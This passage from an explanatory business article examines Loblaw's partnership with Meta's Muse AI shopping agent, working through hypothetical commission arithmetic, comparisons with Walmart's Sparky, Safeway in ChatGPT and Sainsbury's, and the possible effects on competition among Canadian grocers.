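The arrangement could cost Loblaw advertising income. Like many large retailers, Loblaw sells advertising to its suppliers, a business called retail media. It described this business as "margin accretive", meaning it raises the company's overall profit margin. A cereal maker has little reason to pay for an advertisement in PC Express if the household's cereal is chosen in Muse.

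Loblaw could also lose impulse purchases. On the February call, Bank described berries as an impulse category, meaning that people often buy them because they see them. An agent working from a list for tacos wouldn't add berries just because it came across them. It could suggest strawberries for dessert, but Meta would control whether it did.

The risk grows as more of Loblaw's online orders come through Muse. Loblaw could walk away from a bad deal if Muse brought in 1% of those orders, but at 30% it would find it much harder to refuse if Meta asked for a commission, or a higher one. Meta could also connect other grocers and let them compete for the same orders.

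Loblaw could protect itself by keeping its best PC Optimum offers in its own app, which would give regular customers a reason to go there, or by requiring shoppers to pay through PC Express. But either step would make Muse less convenient or more expensive to use, and convenience is the main thing Loblaw is promising.

### What Meta gains

Muse needs a source of income because running an agent uses a lot of computing power. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the subscriptions help cover the computing costs of heavy users.

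Wang also said that Muse carries no advertising, but that Meta is exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in more revenue. Axios didn't report what those opportunities were. A commission on purchases is an obvious possibility, but Wang doesn't appear to have said publicly that Meta takes one or plans to, and Loblaw's release, reposted by Les News Eco, doesn't mention one.

Groceries would suit a commission well because people buy them often. If Meta took a hypothetical 2%, a household that spends $100 a week on groceries would bring it $104 a year without paying for a subscription. The same rate on a $2,000 holiday would bring in $40, probably only once.

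Meta could benefit even without a commission. A household that orders food through Muse every week has a reason to keep the app, and may start using it for travel or pay for a subscription. Switching to a rival agent would also become harder as the household's preferences built up in Muse's memory.

Meta could also earn advertising revenue from Muse in the future. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* points out that Meta could revoke its promise to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems. Merchants can already advertise directly inside ChatGPT in the United States, according to Nichols (2026) in *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*. If Meta allowed this in Muse, it would compete with Loblaw for the same cereal makers' advertising budgets.

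### How would a commission compare with a grocer's profit?

A commission of a few percent sounds small, but a grocer's profit is also only a few percent of sales. Suppose a shopper buys a $100 basket through Muse, and that:

- Loblaw earns its average 2025 profit on the basket. Its profit for common shareholders was $2.667 billion on retail revenue of $63.9 billion, or $4.17 per $100. (This includes profit from the bank it has since sold, so the figure for its shops alone would be somewhat different.)
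- Loblaw pays the whole commission and doesn't raise its prices.
- Loblaw's tax rate is 26.5%, so each dollar of commission reduces its profit after tax by 73.5 cents.

The commission rates in the table are invented. Loblaw's profit on the basket is $4.17 minus 0.735 times the commission.

| Commission | Meta receives | Loblaw's profit after tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | $4.17 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $3.44 |
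| 3% | $3.00 | $1.97 |
| 5% | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $10.00 | −$3.18 |

A 3% commission would take more than half of Loblaw's profit on the basket, and one of about 5.7% would take all of it.

#### Why Loblaw might still agree to pay

An order that Loblaw would otherwise have lost adds much more to its profit than the $4.17 average, because Loblaw pays for its buildings and head office whether or not this shopper orders.

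On average, Loblaw keeps $31.30 of every $100 in sales after paying for the goods. If picking and packing the order costs $12 (another invented figure), an extra $100 order adds $19.30 before tax. Loblaw could pay Meta $5 and still be $14.30 better off.

But if the shopper would have placed the same order in PC Express, Loblaw simply loses $5. The deal therefore depends on the share of Muse orders that are new to Loblaw. If that share is *s*, the average gain per order is:

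$19.30 × *s* − $5

This is positive when *s* is above 26%, so Loblaw gains if more than about one in four Muse orders would otherwise have gone to another grocer.

If Loblaw loses advertising revenue, *s* has to be higher. Suppose suppliers pay Loblaw $2 in advertising for each $100 order in PC Express and nothing for orders in Muse. Loblaw then loses $7 on each order it would have received anyway, so *s* has to be above 33%.

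Loblaw can probably estimate this share for customers who sign in, by checking whether they order less through PC Express or buy less in its stores after they start using Muse. Meta would have more trouble, because it doesn't see what people buy in person.

Shoppers could end up paying some of the commission. If Loblaw charged more in Muse than in its stores, people could avoid the extra cost by ordering directly from Loblaw. If it raised all its prices slightly, in Muse and in stores, people who never use Muse would help pay the commission.

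### What other grocers are doing

Walmart launched its own assistant, Sparky, in Canada on 29 October 2026. Canadians can use it in English or French on Walmart's website and app to compare products, get recommendations and build shopping lists, according to *Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada* (Rivett, 2026). For example, someone planning a holiday dinner can ask for a list within a budget. Walmart plans to add recipe ideas and shopping from pictures.

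With Sparky, Walmart keeps the conversation, the advertising space and the sale. But shoppers have to open Walmart's website or app to use Sparky, so it does little to reach people who plan their dinner elsewhere. Walmart also supplies products to Muse in the United States, as Manic describes, so it isn't relying on Sparky alone.

The American grocer Albertsons also uses both methods. It has its own AI shopping assistant, and on 5 August it made its Safeway stores available in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Albertsons Lets Safeway Customers Shop Using ChatGPT* (2026). A shopper can start with a recipe, a photo or a request such as "Plan pizza night for four". ChatGPT helps fill the cart and then sends the shopper to Safeway to pay, according to OpenAI's *Albertsons Expands OpenAI Partnership, Brings Safeway Shopping Into ChatGPT* (2026).

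#### The British partners

Besides Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Ocado, Muse's British partners include the clothing retailer ASOS, the airline easyJet and the ticket seller Trainline. Business Quarter describes the Sainsbury's arrangement in more detail than Loblaw has described its own. Sainsbury's worked directly with Meta on how Muse uses its online shop. Customers can give Muse a budget, a diet or a meal plan, and it fills a basket from the supermarket's products and promotions. Muse can take account of Nectar Prices (discounts for loyalty members) and of products that Sainsbury's price-matches to the discount chain Aldi. Customers pay through Sainsbury's own checkout.

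Sainsbury's has therefore kept the checkout and the link to its loyalty programme, both of which Loblaw risks losing. It also has its own tool, SmartLists, which has turned meal ideas and handwritten lists into online baskets since October.

| Service | Who runs the assistant | Where the shopper pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sparky | Walmart | Walmart |
| Safeway in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Safeway |
| Loblaw in ChatGPT | OpenAI | PC Express |
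| Sainsbury's in Muse | Meta | Sainsbury's |
| Loblaw in Muse | Meta | Not announced |

The other grocers in the table all kept their own checkout, so Loblaw may well have done the same with Muse. That would make the arrangement less risky for Loblaw than the phrase "from store selection to payment" suggests.

### Do people buy groceries this way?

Many people have tried Muse, but there is little public evidence of how many buy groceries with it. On 22 September, two weeks after its American launch, Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. An app's rank mainly reflects recent downloads, including those by people who never use Muse to buy groceries.

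Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told CBS News that he expects more people to use shopping agents for tedious jobs such as comparing deals, but that he "wouldn't say it's a tipping point".

Survey evidence suggests that groceries are a promising place to start with AI shopping. OpenAI's text about Albertsons cites a February 2026 survey by the retail data company dunnhumby, which found that American shoppers are more open to using AI for groceries than for other purchases. This makes sense because grocery shopping is repetitive and most mistakes cost little money. But shoppers who are open to using AI don't always use it, and OpenAI and Albertsons have an interest in the result.

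Shoppers are less keen on AI when something goes wrong. Retail Insider reported on a survey of 2,273 American online shoppers by Baymard, which researches how people use online stores. Two thirds wanted to deal with a human about a problem with an order. A Muse order could involve Loblaw, Meta and a payment company, so it might take a shopper a while to reach the right person.

There is less evidence from Canada. Neither Loblaw nor Meta has published how many Canadians have bought groceries through Muse. Loblaw's ChatGPT app has been running since February, but the company hasn't said how many people who fill a cart there go on to pay in PC Express.

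That last figure would be especially useful. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people who fill a cart in an assistant pay for it, compared with 500 of every 1,000 in PC Express. The assistant might be putting shoppers off, or it might be attracting people who only wanted to see what dinner would cost. Loblaw would need to know how many of the other 800 bought the food some other way, such as in a store the next day.

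### Do assistants make people spend more?

In February 2026, Walmart's management said that American customers who used Sparky placed orders about 35% larger on average than those who didn't. Rivett notes that this doesn't show that Sparky caused the difference, and that Walmart hasn't published comparable figures for Canada.

People who choose to use Sparky may differ from those who don't. They may have bigger families, or they may use it mainly when they have a lot to buy, since few people need an assistant to order one or two items.

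This could produce the whole difference. Suppose, for example, that all of Walmart's customers place two kinds of order, a $120 weekly shop and a $40 top-up, and that Sparky never changes what anyone buys.

| | Weekly shops | Top-ups | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparky users | 85% | 15% | $108 |
| Everyone else | 50% | 50% | $80 |

The average order is 35% larger among Sparky users, even though Sparky hasn't sold a single extra banana.

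Larger orders also don't always mean higher sales. A household that replaces two $60 orders with one $110 order nearly doubles its average order but spends $10 less.

Walmart could measure Sparky's effect on spending by offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend over several months, including in stores. It would have to count everyone in the first half, whether or not they used Sparky, because otherwise it would again be comparing people who like assistants with people who don't. If a tenth of the customers in that half used Sparky and it made them spend 35% more, the half's average spending would rise by only 3.5%, but Walmart has more than enough customers to detect that.

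The same problem affects the comment by Loblaw's chief financial officer that the company's best customers shop both online and in stores. Shopping online may have made them better customers, or people who buy a lot of food may tend to use both.

Muse could raise or lower how much a shopper spends at Loblaw. It might suggest a dessert that the shopper hadn't thought of, or it might keep to a $90 limit that the shopper would have exceeded in the store.

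### What could this mean for smaller grocers?

A few companies sell most of Canada's groceries. In its 2023 study *Canada Needs More Grocery Competition*, the Competition Bureau found that Loblaw, Metro and Sobeys together had more than $100 billion in sales in 2022. It also found that grocers' gross margins on food had risen by one or two percentage points since 2017. The bureau recommended that governments support independent grocers, new kinds of grocery business and foreign chains that want to enter the market.

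The study came out before Muse existed, but its concerns apply here. An agent could make the market more competitive if it had access to every grocer's prices. Most people don't compare 40 products at five stores, because it would take all evening. Muse could do it in minutes and might find that an independent store they have never visited is $12 cheaper. The bureau has more recently warned that complex pricing makes comparisons harder, and an agent could also work out whether "two for $7" beats a member's price of $3.40.

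It could also save a small grocer from building its own popular app. Online grocery is expensive even for large companies. Empire, which owns Sobeys, wrote down its assets by $746 million as part of an overhaul of its online business, according to Retail Insider's *Empire Company Limited reports Q3 financial results* (2026). Loblaw's online business no longer drags down its profit margin, according to MarketBeat, because outside companies handle deliveries. A small grocer that could reach customers through Muse and hire a delivery company might avoid much of this cost.

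But an agent connected only to Loblaw could make the market less competitive. If Muse can fill a Loblaw basket in one step but has trouble using an independent grocer's website, most users will probably buy from Loblaw. Switching grocers would also become more inconvenient as Muse stored more of a household's usual Loblaw products.

Small grocers would also have trouble supplying the product and stock data Muse needs. Loblaw has a central catalogue and a staff of programmers, while an independent store may have only a basic website and no reliable record of what is in stock.

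A commission would also hurt independent grocers more than Loblaw, which could probably use its size to negotiate a lower rate. Suppose an independent grocer sells $10 million of food a year and makes a pre-tax profit of 2%, or $200,000. If a tenth of its existing sales moved to Muse and Meta charged 5% on them, the grocer would pay $50,000, a quarter of its profit.

The benefits depend largely on whether other grocers can join on similar terms. Neither company has said that the arrangement is exclusive, and Meta signed up several competing British food retailers at once, so it has no obvious reason to stop at one in Canada. The Competition Bureau has already objected to property controls, which are clauses that large grocers use to keep rivals from opening stores on nearby land. An exclusive place in a popular AI agent could shut out rivals in a similar way.
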